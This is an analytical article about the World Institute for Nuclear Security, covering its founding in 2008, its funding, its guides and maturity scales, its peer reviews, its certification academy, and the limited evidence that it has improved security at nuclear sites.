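# The World Institute for Nuclear Security and what industry security bodies can achieve

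## Why was the World Institute for Nuclear Security founded?

The World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS) is a non-governmental membership organisation in Vienna. Its members are people and organisations that help protect nuclear and other radioactive material from theft and sabotage, and it exists to help them learn from one another. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington charity, set it up in 2008 with a professional society and the US government. Fifteen years later it had roughly 8,000 members in 163 countries, by NTI's count. WINS has no authority over its members. It does not issue licences, and it reviews sites only on request.

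### What there is to steal or sabotage

Two materials matter most, because a state or a capable terrorist group could build a nuclear weapon from either. One is highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20% of the atoms are uranium-235, compared with 3 to 5% in the fuel of most power reactors. The other is plutonium that has been chemically separated from spent fuel. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates that the world held about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025 (*The 2025 update on fissile material stocks*, 2026).

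A nuclear weapon takes very little uranium. In *Plenary Address to the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management 2008 Conference*, William Tobey (2008) put 330 tonnes of Russian uranium at more than 13,000 weapons' worth, or about 25 kilograms each. At the time, Tobey ran non-proliferation work at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's warheads.

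An association of civil companies has little say over about 1,100 tonnes of the uranium, nearly nine-tenths of the total, because it is in weapons or in stocks open to weapons programmes. By contrast, IPFM counts 430 of the 570 tonnes of plutonium as unavailable for weapons. This includes the 116.8 tonnes and 99.5 tonnes that Britain and France respectively declare as civilian, and 44.4 tonnes that Japan owns.

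In 1992 a worker at a research centre in Podolsk, Russia, stole 1.4 kilograms of highly enriched uranium between May and September to sell on the black market, according to World Nuclear News' *Security of Russian nuclear facilities enhanced*. Bunn's *Beyond Crises* cites some 18 cases of theft or loss of plutonium or highly enriched uranium from 1993 to 2007. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body in Vienna that advises states on nuclear security, had documented these cases, and the states concerned had confirmed them. The true number may be higher, because the count excludes any theft that went unnoticed, for example at a site with poor bookkeeping.

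An attacker could also release radioactivity without stealing anything, by wrecking the cooling of a reactor or a spent fuel store. Many more countries have facilities that could be sabotaged in this way than have material for a bomb. In its index of nuclear security, NTI (2023) ranked 22 countries with a kilogram or more of weapons-usable material on how well they guard it against theft, and 46 countries and Taiwan on how well they protect their facilities from sabotage. Hospitals and factories also use radioactive sources. These can't produce a nuclear explosion, but a criminal could combine one with ordinary explosives to make a dirty bomb, which could contaminate a city district.

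All this falls under nuclear security, the protection of material and sites against deliberate acts. Nuclear safety is the prevention of accidents and the limiting of their effects. The two overlap in the plant itself, since a cooling pump can stop because a bearing wore out or because someone cut its cable, and the same backup pump helps in both cases. Unlike safety, security has to account for an adversary, such as a thief who may seek out the worst-run plant in the world.

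### Who has to guard it

Responsibility for nuclear security starts with the state. The Institute of Nuclear Materials Management (INMM) is a professional society based in the United States. Its *International Best Practices in Nuclear Material Protection, Control and Accountability*, a list that experts drew up at a workshop in Prague, first recommends that each state establish a legal and regulatory framework. Under such a framework, a regulator, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the United States, licenses and inspects sites. The operator, the company or public body that holds the licence, controls the gates, checks staff and keeps account of the material day to day.

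The state sets a design basis threat, which describes the attackers that the operator must be able to stop, including, for example, how many they are, what weapons they carry and whether an employee is helping them. The operator plans the site's defences against that description, and the state's own forces are responsible for anything stronger.

Nuclear security has fewer rules at the international level than at the national level. Decker and Rauhut point out that the IAEA's security guidelines are voluntary and leave much to national regulators, whose experience and budgets vary. In aviation and shipping, by contrast, treaties oblige states to comply with standards and submit to regular audits. NSGEG's *Promoting Greater Transparency for Effective Nuclear Security* (2013), a report from a group of governance experts, notes that nations also treat nuclear security as their own affair and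 generally limit information about it.

Nuclear operators had added their own layer of safety oversight well before 2008. US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, to evaluate one another's reactors. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) followed in 1989, after the Chernobyl disaster, and does similar work worldwide. Security had no equivalent. Mother Jones' *Delayed Nuclear Reaction* called it "an ad hoc affair", with each facility or country left more or less to its own devices. That description is harsh on countries with strict regulators, but there was little cooperation across borders.

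### From a speech to an institute

The attacks of 11 September 2001 made nuclear terrorism seem much more likely. Al Qaeda had reportedly sought a nuclear weapon since the early 1990s, and by 2005 both leaders of the official inquiry into the attacks had called nuclear terrorism the greatest threat facing the United States.

NTI, founded in 2001 by the former US senator Sam Nunn and the media owner Ted Turner, was already working on the problem. The charity funds projects as well as campaigning. According to its *Annual Report 2005*, its $5 million commitment secured an agreement between governments to move poorly guarded highly enriched uranium, enough for two and a half bombs, from a site outside Belgrade.

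In 2005 NTI's president, Charles Curtis, took a proposal to INMM's annual meeting. The fullest account of that appeal is his speech to the same audience four years later, *NTI President Charles B. Curtis speaks at the 50th Annual meeting*. He recalled reminding members of a 1970 report in which INMM had bluntly criticised the Atomic Energy Commission, then the government's nuclear agency, over its safeguards for material in transport. He wanted a comparable act of leadership. Governments had launched many programmes since 2001, he argued, but nobody had a formal plan to identify the world's best security practices or to put them in place at every site. He believed that regulators could not do this efficiently but that the profession could do it voluntarily.

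Curtis did not explain why regulators were the wrong people. The most likely reason is that regulators have authority only within their own country and usually make rules, whereas Curtis wanted sites in different countries to share methods.

INMM immediately formed a committee of its fellows. A coordinating committee of INMM, NTI and the Department of Energy followed, and a series of workshops led to a business plan. Some of the groundwork may predate the speech. INMM's *Global Best Practices for Nuclear Materials Management* describes two week-long, NTI-sponsored workshops in Prague, where several dozen international experts at each agreed on good methods of accounting for and physically protecting material. INMM dates the Prague meetings to June 2005 on that page and to June 2004 on another. Another workshop, in Washington in May 2007, drew people from only four countries, all with large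 nuclear programmes.

These meetings also settled that the new body would deal in best practices. INMM defines a best practice as a method that experienced practitioners have identified and documented as more effective or less costly. It is not a standard or a requirement, so operators can choose not to act on it.

WINS was launched in Vienna on 29 September 2008, the opening day of the IAEA's annual General Conference. The agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, shared the platform with Nunn and the US energy secretary, Samuel Bodman. According to NTI's *WINS is Launched in Vienna*, NTI committed $3 million with support from the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, the Department of Energy matched that amount, and Norway gave $100,000 to help security staff from developing countries take part. Canada's government also made a founding grant, according to WINS's *The Journey So Far*.

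Arnaudo's *New Global Nuclear Security Institute Formed* describes the $6 million as an annual budget, but the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Gets Boost with Initiative Aimed at Private Sector* describes it as starting donations, with an annual budget of $8 million to follow within two years. The IAEA's account fits the pledges better, since the $6 million is the sum of the two American grants.

The campaigners chose a practitioner, Roger Howsley, as the first executive director. He had spent 27 years at British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), where he had been responsible for plutonium himself and later ran security and safeguards for a group with 17,000 employees in 16 countries. He had also co-chaired the police force responsible for the armed defence of Britain's civil nuclear sites. WINS registered as an Austrian association that October and opened its office in January 2009.

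### The founders' case

In World Nuclear News' *WINS for security cooperation*, published before the launch, Howsley gave the practical case for copying WANO. Security managers everywhere protect the same kinds of material in the same types of building and need to keep unauthorised people out, so they have plenty to teach one another. Yet they sometimes faced restrictions on whom they could talk to, and their professional training lagged behind that of their colleagues in safety. Howsley thought they could compare ways of managing security without discussing any site's specific defences. Ten years later, in *Remarks by Former Senator Sam Nunn at the World Institute for Nuclear*, Nunn listed the lack of a security equivalent to WANO among the reasons the institute had been necessary.

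The founders appealed to operators' self-interest. People in the industry already said that an accident anywhere is an accident everywhere, and Nunn applied the same idea to terrorism. He warned at the launch that an attack anywhere would "cast a dark cloud over the entire nuclear community", wherever the material came from. If the public and governments would not distinguish between careful and careless companies, even a careful company had an interest in improving security at careless ones on the other side of the world.

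This is a sound reason to want a common effort but a weaker reason to pay for one, because an operator that contributes nothing benefits from the industry's good name as much as one that does. Economists call this free-riding, and the founders seem to have been aware of the problem. When Curtis urged INMM's members to sign up their companies and agencies in 2009, he added as a further incentive that membership would be free for the next year and a half.

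Nunn also argued, in the Council of American Ambassadors' *The World Institute for Nuclear Security*, that terrorists will look for the place where material is most vulnerable, not the place that has the most of it, so security worldwide is only as strong as its weakest link. If only the well-run sites join a voluntary body and improve, a thief has more reason to try the others. That is why the institute originally aimed to include every institution responsible for nuclear and radioactive material. At the launch, Nunn called this the "ultimate goal" and said each institution should both share what it knew and learn from others. Work would begin with highly enriched uranium and plutonium.

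Taken literally, that goal included the weapons establishments, since they hold most of the uranium. Howsley expected membership to spread to military, police and government organisations. By 2018 Nunn was calling the goal "a bold and ambitious strategy for an NGO", and he reported that WINS had more than 5,000 members. That figure does not show how close WINS had come to the goal, because individuals can join as well as organisations, and many members may work at the same site.

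INPO and WANO were each created after a disaster, and the people behind WINS hoped to act before one happened, as Nuclear Engineering International noted at the time. Curtis told reporters, "We can't afford to wait for a security Chernobyl before we act" (Heinrich, 2008, *Agency founded to shore up nuclear security*, Reuters). Nunn observed that the world had experienced a catastrophe caused by a lack of safety, but never one caused by a major security lapse.

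This is a strong argument for acting early, but acting early meant that the founders of WINS could not rely on the fear that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had created in nuclear companies. The attacks of 2001 did not hit a nuclear site, and they probably frightened governments more than utilities, which would fit with who paid for WINS.

The founders did not propose to compel anyone. At the launch, Curtis said that WINS was not a policing organisation and that "No regulatory framework is going to arise from this", according to AFP's *New institute set up to prevent nuclear theft, terrorism* (2008). On the same day, Howsley promised that WINS would "fill dangerous gaps in existing government and international regulatory efforts". For both statements to be true, operators would have to fill the gaps voluntarily.

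### Whose institute is it?

WINS describes itself as "member-driven", and its members include regulators, police officers and academics as well as companies. People often call it operator-led, which is an easy mistake to make about a body modelled on WANO. Arnaudo was already writing of "an expanded association of operators" in the year WINS was launched.

Reporting from Vienna, Reuters credited WINS to "U.S. non-proliferation campaigners", and AFP called it the brainchild of NTI. The first two board members were Curtis, who chaired the board, and Nancy Jo Nicholas, a past president of INMM who worked at Los Alamos, the US weapons laboratory. Executives from two nuclear companies, AREVA of France and Bruce Power of Canada, joined them by the end of 2010. No operator appears among the founding donors. Bodman (2008), in *World Institute for Nuclear Security Launch*, could only encourage the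 private sector to support the undertaking.

Nuclear companies founded INPO and WANO after seeing how another company's accident could harm them. People outside those companies, or professionals below board level within them, founded WINS because they thought operators should do more, and they found the money to invite them to do so.

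## What does WINS do, and who pays for it?

WINS runs meetings and training courses, publishes guides, certifies individuals and reviews security at sites that ask and pay for it. It spent €3.8 million in 2025 and had 17 staff at the end of that year, four fewer than a year earlier. WINS says that membership and events are free. It describes its role as complementary to that of the IAEA, which deals with governments. WINS works with the people who do the work, such as operators, regulators, carriers and suppliers.

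### Meetings and courses

WINS held 17 events in 2025, ten of them in person. Its *Annual Report 2025* counts 713 participants: 419 in webinars, 194 in workshops and round tables, 89 in training courses and 11 in a meeting of volunteers who promote its certificates.

The workshops are small. One in Vienna in April 2025 had 45 participants from 13 countries and five international organisations. They discussed the security of nuclear supply chains, including how to guard against counterfeit parts and make security part of purchasing. Experts usually give presentations, and a facilitator then asks participants to compare how they handle the same problem.

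Some events are exercises. In Mexico, 29 people from six countries toured the national nuclear research institute and then played outside evaluators assessing a site's cybersecurity. In Vienna, participants from Ukraine, Iraq, Libya and a dozen other places worked through a scenario in which war or civil unrest put radioactive sources at risk. Since 2024 WINS has also run the Cyber Nuclear Forum, which NTI had hosted for five years. Its members are cybersecurity specialists from nuclear facilities and related organisations.

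The training courses last between two days and a week. In 2025, WINS twice taught a five-day cybersecurity course with Lancaster University in England and the Austrian Institute of Technology. At a technical university in Kyiv, Ukrainian experts gave a two-day course, in Ukrainian, on managing the security of radioactive sources. In South Africa, WINS taught specialists how to train their own colleagues.

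About half as many people attended WINS events in 2025 as in 2024, when 1,447 took part, according to WINS's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Most of the fall was in webinars. In 2024 WINS had held its biggest online event up to then, on using artificial intelligence to protect nuclear sites, for which some 700 people registered and around 300 turned up. But workshops and courses, where security managers can talk to one another at length, also drew nearly a fifth fewer people in 2025.

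### How a guide leads to a score

Each of WINS's best practice guides covers one aspect of managing security. WINS finished revising the whole series in 2024. In 2025 it published an updated guide, *Managing Insider Threats in the Nuclear Industry*, on employees who might use their access, authority or knowledge to do harm or help someone else do so. After reading a guide, managers answer a questionnaire about their own organisation and use the answers to place it on a five-level "maturity scale".

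WINS's *Methodology for assessing the effectiveness of security arrangements at gamma irradiation facilities* (2024) is a good example of how this works. It is for plants that use radiation from cobalt-60 to sterilise goods such as medical supplies. WINS wrote it with the plants' trade association, four companies contributed their experience, and the US Department of Energy supported the work.

One to three assessors, who may be the plant's own staff or outsiders, spend up to two days on site. They can look at seven areas: governance, physical protection, response to incidents, security culture, cybersecurity, information security and personnel. On governance, they ask managers questions such as these:

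- Is there a written policy on the security of the radioactive sources?
- Do job descriptions include responsibility for security?
- How does information about threats reach the organisation, and then its staff?
- What are the security objectives, and how do you demonstrate that you meet them?
- What does security cost, and what is the main reason for the cost?

The assessors record each answer and whether it came from a document, an interview or their own observation. This makes it harder for a manager to take credit for a policy that nobody can show them. The assessors then look for the description that best fits the plant. The five descriptions for governance are roughly as follows, with level 1 the best.

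| Level | Label | Senior managers' approach to security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resilient | They are convinced that a threat exists, treat security as an integral part of the company's risks and plan for the whole life of each source. |
| 2 | Proactive | They generally believe in the threat, are beginning to treat security as a company risk and plan for the whole life of each source. |
| 3 | Compliant | They understand that a threat exists and have begun to write suitable policies, but have given only brief thought to old sources. |
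| 4 | Reactive | They do not believe the plant faces any threat, leave security to one officer and have no plan for old sources. |
| 5 | Vulnerable | Much the same as level 4. |

Suppose a plant's managers accept that someone might try to steal a source. They think it would be a good idea to treat security as a business risk, and they have drafted their first policies for doing so. That puts the plant at level 3, which WINS and the trade association regard as the minimum. Both encourage plants to reach level 2, which would require the managers to start treating security as a business risk in practice and to decide what happens to each source at the end of its life. An identical plant whose managers thought nobody would ever attack it would be at level 4 for governance, however good its fences were.

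No formula turns answers into a level, so the result depends on the assessors' judgement. The difference between managers who "generally understand" that a threat exists (level 3) and those who "generally believe" it (level 2) is slight, so two careful assessors could easily disagree. Levels 4 and 5 are almost impossible to tell apart. A scale like this is probably more useful for starting a conversation among managers, or for following one plant over several years, than for comparing plants.

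The 2016 edition of WINS's *Nuclear Security Culture* includes an anonymous staff survey for managers to use. Employees rate their agreement with 20 statements from 1 to 9, such as that senior managers think security is important, or that their own managers sometimes expect them to take shortcuts. For about a third of the statements, the good answer is to disagree, which helps to catch people who tick "strongly agree" without reading. WINS advises against letting the security department run the survey, because colleagues might suspect it of self-interest. At a site with 1,000 employees, about 285 need to reply for a margin of error of five percentage points.

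The survey informs a judgement on another five-level scale, but the levels do not match those for irradiation plants. The 2016 scale puts an organisation that sees security as a matter of following the regulator's rules at level 4, while the newer one labels level 3 "compliant".

WINS has a policy of never acquiring or storing sensitive information about its members, so it does not collect the scores and can't know how many sites have assessed themselves or how they did. Its latest yearly figures for all publications are 1,600 printed copies and 1,898 downloads, which is modest for an organisation with more than 10,000 members. A guide can still have an effect if a regulator reads it. An official at Zambia's radiation regulator told WINS that the guides had directly informed the country's draft nuclear security regulations, so some voluntary recommendations may become binding on operators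 there.

### Reviews for sale

An operator can hire WINS to conduct a peer review, in which experienced practitioners examine the operator's security and recommend improvements. Unlike most of what WINS does, this is a commercial service. WINS completed only one review in 2024, for a large nuclear operator, and noted at the time that the nuclear industry has very few ways for companies to review one another's security.

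The review is confidential and its results belong solely to the host. Under the procedure for irradiation plants, which WINS revised after a pilot in 2022, the host agrees the scope in advance and can exclude whole areas. It also has a say in choosing the experts, who may have to sign a confidentiality agreement and who destroy or return sensitive information afterwards. Nobody may quote or circulate the report without the host's approval, and only the host is responsible for acting on it. If the reviewers find a possible breach of regulations, WINS expects the plant to correct it immediately and to inform the authorities "as appropriate".

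There are good reasons for these terms. A report on a site's weaknesses would help an attacker, and few operators would invite reviewers who might publish their findings or send them to a competitor. But the terms also prevent other operators and the public from learning which sites did badly. If the host ignores the report, WINS cannot make it act. The sites that buy a review are also likely to be ones whose managers already take security seriously, whereas Nunn's argument about the weakest link was about sites whose managers do not.

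WINS works with some operators on longer projects. In February 2026 managers from Energoatom, which runs Ukraine's nuclear power stations, spent two days with WINS setting priorities for an 18-month project. They chose insider threats and cybersecurity as the main subjects, according to Energoatom (2026).

### Who belongs to it

At the end of 2025, WINS had 10,406 individual members in 169 countries. It checks applicants' credentials in two stages but charges them nothing. To mark its 10,000th member that September, it profiled a student from Nigeria, an insurance professional from Japan and a nuclear engineer from Ukraine.

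The membership total is closer to the number of people who have ever signed up than to the number who take part. In 2025, 1,284 people joined and the membership grew by 1,193, so only about 90 people left, or fewer than 1% of those who were members at the start of the year. Professions lose a larger share than that to retirement alone. Membership is free, so many people probably stay on the list after they change jobs or lose interest.

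The founders wanted to begin with the sites that held highly enriched uranium and plutonium. But in 2025 Nigeria had the most new members, with 184, followed by Britain with 173, the United States with 77, and then Pakistan and Kenya. Neither Nigeria nor Kenya has a nuclear power station, but both have hospitals and companies that use radioactive sources.

Industry is a minority of the membership. WINS divides its members by type of employer, and no category exceeds 17%, so "Industry and end-users" accounts for at most about 1,770 people. Vendors and consultants are in a separate category, and the two categories together make up at most about a third of members. The rest work for regulators, other government bodies, universities, police forces and international organisations, among others.

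Companies are better represented at events. Industry and end-users made up 29% of participants in 2025, up from 19% in 2024 and just behind regulators and their technical advisers at 30%. But the total audience halved in the same period, so if the percentages apply to everyone who took part, the number of people from industry fell from about 275 to just over 200.

Industry has a larger share of WINS's five-member board than of its membership, but people who made their careers in government are still in the majority. The chair, John Barrett, is a former Canadian ambassador who later ran the country's nuclear trade association. Until December 2024 the chair was Tobey, the former US non-proliferation official. Chris Chater, the only board member from a commercial nuclear operator, is chief technical officer of Urenco, which enriches uranium for power stations. Kathleen Heppell-Masys is a vice-president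 of Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, a state-owned company. The other two are a former deputy head of the IAEA and a retired Dutch diplomat.

### Where the money comes from

WINS's income fell slightly in 2025 and its spending rose.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | €4,049,078 | €3,908,356 |
| Income from delivered programmes | €3,576,155 | €3,538,269 |
| Corporate donations and other income | €472,923 | €370,087 |
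| Spending | €3,650,587 | €3,782,995 |
| Money held for specific programmes, end of year | €4,132,761 | €2,749,150 |
| Operating reserves, end of year | €150,000 | €150,000 |

The annual report's figures for 2025 income and spending are under a heading dated 2024. This must be a mistake, because WINS had already published different figures for 2024.

WINS earned nine-tenths of its 2025 income from delivered programmes, meaning particular projects that it carried out. The accounts do not break this down by donor, but most of the funders that WINS names are governments or public agencies. Norway is paying for a project on regional cooperation in West Africa. Sweden's radiation safety authority funds scholarships for young Ukrainians, and Canada supported the course for trainers in South Africa.

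Canada's foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, has agreed to give WINS C$4.5 million between December 2023 and March 2027, according to its *Nuclear security training to nuclear authorities*. Spread evenly, that would be around €0.9 million a year, or a quarter of WINS's programme income. The agreement covers training for Latin America, South Africa and South-East Asia, which should follow gender equality principles.

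The United States is still a major funder. HigherGov, a commercial database of US public spending, lists a grant for improving nuclear security worldwide that was originally worth $1.25 million and due to end in September 2025. By November 2025 the government had extended it to June 2027 and raised the total to $5.06 million, though some of the increase may date from before 2025. The listing shows no sign of an American withdrawal in 2025, but the Canadian and American agreements now both expire in the first half of 2027.

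WINS has little to fall back on if its funding is not renewed. Its reserves of €150,000 would cover about two weeks of spending. It also had €252,234 of unrestricted money for developing the institute, but together these would last less than six weeks. The money it held for specific programmes fell by a third during 2025, from about 14 months' worth of work to nine. The fall may only reflect timing, since donors often pay in instalments.

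WINS seems to find it hard to raise money that isn't tied to a project. The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, gave it $100,000 for general operations in 2018, a quarter of what it had given for a specific project the year before. The accounts also list "corporate donations and other income", but this may not be money from companies. "Corporate" could instead refer to the running of WINS itself, as it appears to elsewhere in the accounts.

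Because donors pay, a student in Nigeria can join WINS, and WINS does not depend on the goodwill of the companies whose security it hopes to improve. Donors benefit too. If an attack anywhere would harm everyone, it makes sense for Canada to pay for training in South Africa. But donors choose the regions and often the subjects of its work, and WINS has to satisfy them to survive. It has an outside auditor check that it follows US rules on federal grants, and it uses its annual member survey partly to support new funding proposals.

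Companies have much less at stake. An operator whose employees are members pays no subscription for them and makes no promise about its own security. WINS can expel an individual who breaks its code of conduct, but that would have little effect on the employer.

In 2025 WINS added a corporate membership programme to its main areas of work. Operators, suppliers, law firms and insurers can apply. WINS's *Our Members* lists the benefits as discounts on certification, early access to training, invitations to forums for corporate members and the chance to sponsor events. WINS gives the price only on request. If enough companies join, their fees could provide some of the unrestricted income that WINS lacks.

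Corporate members may also display a WINS logo to show regulators and business partners their "commitment to nuclear security". WINS could withdraw the logo from a company; previously, it had little it could take away. WINS says it checks whether each applicant fits its mission and values, but its published terms do not require a company to reach level 3 on any maturity scale or to allow a reviewer on site.

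## What does WINS certification involve, and has WINS improved security?

WINS requires more of individuals than of companies. Since 2014 its training programme, the WINS Academy, has awarded a professional title to people who pass an exam in nuclear security. More than 1,500 people have earned one, but most of the recent learners studied on scholarships, and no regulator appears to require the title. Many members report that WINS has changed how they work, but nobody has measured whether their sites have become harder to steal from or sabotage.

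### A profession without a qualification

Until 2014, employers hiring someone to run security at a nuclear site could not ask for a professional qualification comparable to an accountant's. WINS notes that the industry often required certificates from safety staff but not from security managers. Battistella, Johnson and Howsley, who all worked for WINS, put this down partly to the lack of internationally recognised criteria for training and certifying security managers.

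When the WINS Academy opened, WINS estimated that over 200,000 people worldwide were responsible for the security of nuclear and radioactive material, and that employers would need about 20,000 trained professionals a year, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

The people in charge may still have been competent. Howsley had run security for BNFL without a certificate, because none existed. But a new employer or a foreign government had no easy way to check what a security manager knew. Newcomers also struggled to find training. In WINS (2017) surveys of people it had certified, 97% said they had previously had little or no opportunity for training in nuclear security. The figure for the whole workforce was probably lower, because these people had sought out a course and 59% of them had five years' experience or less.

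### From enrolment to title

A learner joins WINS and then chooses one of nine modules. The foundation module covers the basics, and the others cover transport, cybersecurity, radioactive sources, governance, regulation, incident management, programme management, and security for scientists, technicians and engineers. The Academy requires no previous knowledge or experience, so both students and heads of security can enrol.

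Each module takes about 40 hours, according to WINS's *Why Certify?*. Learners work at their own pace, online or from a textbook. Much of the material consists of real cases. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2022) supplied one, and regulators from other countries contributed to the same module.

Someone who takes the full package has six months to finish the module and pass the exam. Pearson VUE, a commercial testing company, supervises candidates at its test centres or online. The cybersecurity exam has 45 multiple-choice questions to answer in 45 minutes, with a pass mark of 65%, or 30 correct answers, according to WINS's *Cybersecurity in the Nuclear Industry*. Candidates whose first language isn't English get another 15 minutes.

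Anyone who passes the foundation exam becomes a Certified Nuclear Security fundamentals Professional (CNSfP). Passing any of the other eight exams earns the title Certified Nuclear Security specialised Professional (CNSsP). Candidates can take the modules in any order, so someone can earn the specialised title without passing the foundation exam. Under the original rules, most candidates had to pass both the foundation exam and a specialist one to earn the title Certified Nuclear Security Professional. One exam is now enough to earn a title, though WINS says that the modules and exams are as rigorous as before.

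WINS's *Nuclear Security Programme Management* lists the module's online course, textbook and exam at €300 each, or €900 together, and a retake at €300. WINS also has a general price list, probably out of date, that puts a full package at €500. Candidates can pay for the exam alone, though WINS advises against skipping the module.

WINS offers scholarships that cover all three parts. They are open to women, and to men from certain countries whose jobs involve nuclear or radioactive source security, and WINS chooses the recipients.

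The title lasts five years, up from three in 2016, when the White House's *Joint Statement on Certified Training* described the scheme. Holders can renew it by, for example, completing another module or filling in an assessment form about their continued professional development.

The exam is a reasonable test of whether someone knows the material, but not of whether they could persuade a board to pay for better defences or keep a control room working during an attack. WINS compares its graduates to doctors and lawyers, who usually need years of study and supervised practice as well as exams. Outside auditors check the Academy against an international standard for training providers, but the standard covers how WINS runs its courses, and the auditors don't check how graduates perform once they return to their sites.

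### What governments promised

The Academy opened in March 2014 alongside the Nuclear Security Summit in The Hague, the third of four such meetings of world leaders. At the summit, 35 states signed a joint statement on strengthening nuclear security. Among other things, they agreed to ensure that "management and personnel with accountability for nuclear security are demonstrably competent".

Battistella and her co-authors considered this the hardest of the statement's four commitments to measure and deliver. Each state could decide how to meet it. It could improve its own training and certification or support WINS's guides and courses. *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* pointed out that Russia, Pakistan, India, China and South Africa were still outside the agreement at the start of 2016.

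At the last summit, in Washington in 2016, Canada led a smaller group of 12 states that backed the Academy by name in the *Joint Statement on Certified Training for Nuclear Security Management* (2016). That December, the IAEA sent the statement to all its member states as information circular INFCIRC/901. The agency issues such circulars at governments' request, and doing so does not make the contents binding.

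The 12 states promised to help the Academy expand through "advocacy, peer review support, contributions, or by other means as necessary", but none promised to make its own security managers take the exam. A government can keep its promise by giving WINS money or speaking well of it.

WINS's *Certified Training for Nuclear Security Management* now lists 15 states, after Jordan, Romania and Malaysia joined the first 12. Malaysia joined last, in early 2018, judging by the additions to the IAEA's *Communication Dated 1 December 2016 Received From the Permanent Mission of Canada*. The list includes the United States and Britain, but not France or Japan, which both own large stocks of civilian plutonium. It also does not include any of the five countries that were outside the 2014 agreement in early 2016.

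WINS wanted governments to require certification. About 18 months after the launch, Battistella and her co-authors urged states to introduce national requirements for it, which they expected to become the norm within five to ten years. Decker and Rauhut (2016), in *The Quest for Nuclear Security Standards*, also thought certification could become a de facto industry standard.

The ten years are now over, and there is no sign that any regulator requires the certificate. WINS would have good reason to advertise such a rule, but its annual report and its promotional material for the Academy mention none. The certificate has some official recognition. ONR helped with the course, and Britain's National College for Nuclear endorses the specialist exam, according to an advertisement from the Nuclear Industry Association, a British trade body. But making the exam compulsory would give a private association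 in Vienna a say in who may run security at a country's nuclear sites, which few governments are likely to want.

### Who takes the exam, and who pays

WINS had issued about 120 certificates by late 2015. It had certified 334 people by its tenth anniversary in 2018 and had 1,457 alumni by the end of 2025. That is less than 1% of the 200,000 people who WINS estimates do this kind of work.

WINS awarded 326 certifications in 2025, but the number of alumni rose by about 230. Some of the 326 were probably second titles or renewals, and some new holders may not have joined the alumni network. Learners scheduled 546 exams that year. About 220 of these did not lead to a certification in 2025, because the candidate failed, missed the exam or had chosen a later date.

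The Academy gave out 343 scholarships in 2025 and sold 96 full courses, so nearly four in five of these learners paid nothing. Donors pay for the scholarships. Canada, for example, gave WINS C$4.8 million between 2021 and 2023 for a project that included scholarships, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Strengthening Competencies for Sustainable Nuclear Security*.

This suggests that employers' demand is weak. A fee of €900 is trivial for a company that runs a nuclear site, so many more employers would pay it if they believed that certified managers made their sites noticeably safer, or if customers and insurers asked for the title. Some of the 96 buyers must also have been individuals spending their own money. Even if all 96 had paid €900, WINS would have received only about €86,000, or 2% of its income.

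The ratio of scholarships to purchases exaggerates the problem. Few people buy what they can get free, and many scholarships go to people whose employers could not afford the course. The figure of 96 also excludes anyone who bought only the textbook, the online course or the exam. But these reasons do not easily explain the low number of purchases in rich countries, where most men do not seem to qualify for a scholarship.

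Only 8% of the people WINS surveyed for its 2017 report said they sought certification because their employer required it, while 92% wanted to improve their professional profile and 57% mentioned a discount or scholarship. After certification, half took on significantly more responsibility and 13% received a promotion or a pay rise. Some of them would have advanced anyway, since most were early in their careers in nuclear security.

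### What members report

WINS has probably improved security at some sites. Members describe specific changes they made after using its guides or attending its events, but the number of sites and the size of the improvements are unknown. Most of the evidence comes from surveys WINS ran itself.

Two of the earliest surveys, WINS (2015) and WINS (2016), found almost unanimous approval. In his speech at the tenth anniversary, Nunn called the 2017 result the "most important and most impactful for the world". A later survey, WINS (2019), covered only people who had recently attended an event.

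| Survey | Replies | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Members, 2014/15 | Over 500 | 91.8% of those with a view had modified their approach to security because of WINS |
| Members, 2015/16 | Over 450 | 95% had changed their approach |
| Members, 2017 | Not stated | Over 80% had modified and improved their practices |
| Event participants, December 2018 to June 2019 | Not stated | 71% had modified their approach, and 60% had suggested improvements to their managers |
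| Members, 2025 | About 650 | On average, 4.1 out of 5 for whether WINS had strengthened their competence and professionalism |

The lower figures in later years do not show that WINS became less useful, because members were looking back on all their dealings with WINS, while the 2019 participants were asked about events in the previous few months. WINS's 2025 annual report gives no figure for changed practices, so the latest survey can't show whether its usefulness declined.

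A bigger problem is that the respondents were not typical members. The 650 replies in 2025 came from about 6% of the membership, and at least 31% of respondents had attended a WINS event that year. The share among all members cannot have been much above 7%, because events drew only 713 participants in total. Members who had lost interest or found nothing useful were much less likely to reply. The survey is therefore a fair guide to the views of active members, but not of all 10,000.

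Respondents were also judging their own work, and nobody checked what they had done. A manager who reorganised a site's defences and one who added a slide to a staff presentation could both truthfully say that they had modified their approach. Many respondents had reason to be grateful to WINS, which had given them free events and often a free course.

In a testimonial in the 2017 report, a scientific officer at a research centre in north-eastern Nigeria, where the armed group Boko Haram was active, wrote that after the WINS programme he could say confidently that his centre was secure against the group. He may have been right, but establishing that would require testing the centre's defences, which the WINS exam does not do.

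The same report is inconsistent about the share of people who said certification had made them more efficient, giving 83% in one place and 70% in another.

Donors receive similar evidence. One result Canada's foreign ministry lists for its 2021 to 2023 grant is that over 75% of women and 81% of men who answered a survey about WINS courses reported improved competence. WINS now advertises that 90% of its alumni have become better at addressing threats, which is also the alumni's own assessment.

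### Changes that someone could check

Accounts of particular changes are more convincing than percentages, because an outsider could in principle verify them. Participants in the 2019 survey said that they had, for example:

- reviewed all their site's arrangements against insider threats
- held more drills
- introduced checks on whether staff were trustworthy
- changed reporting lines so that senior managers heard more about security.

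All of these could make a site safer, although WINS did not publish how many people had made each change or where they worked.

The most detailed case is from EDF Energy, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations. Anne Cooper, an internal regulator there, had to compare the company's stations with international best practice. She told WINS that she had used its guides to build a framework for assessing the stations' security practices and culture and finding gaps. EDF Energy had already decided to make the assessment, so the guides may have improved it without being the reason for it. Cooper gave her account after winning a prize in WINS's members' survey, and she did not describe what the company found or fixed.

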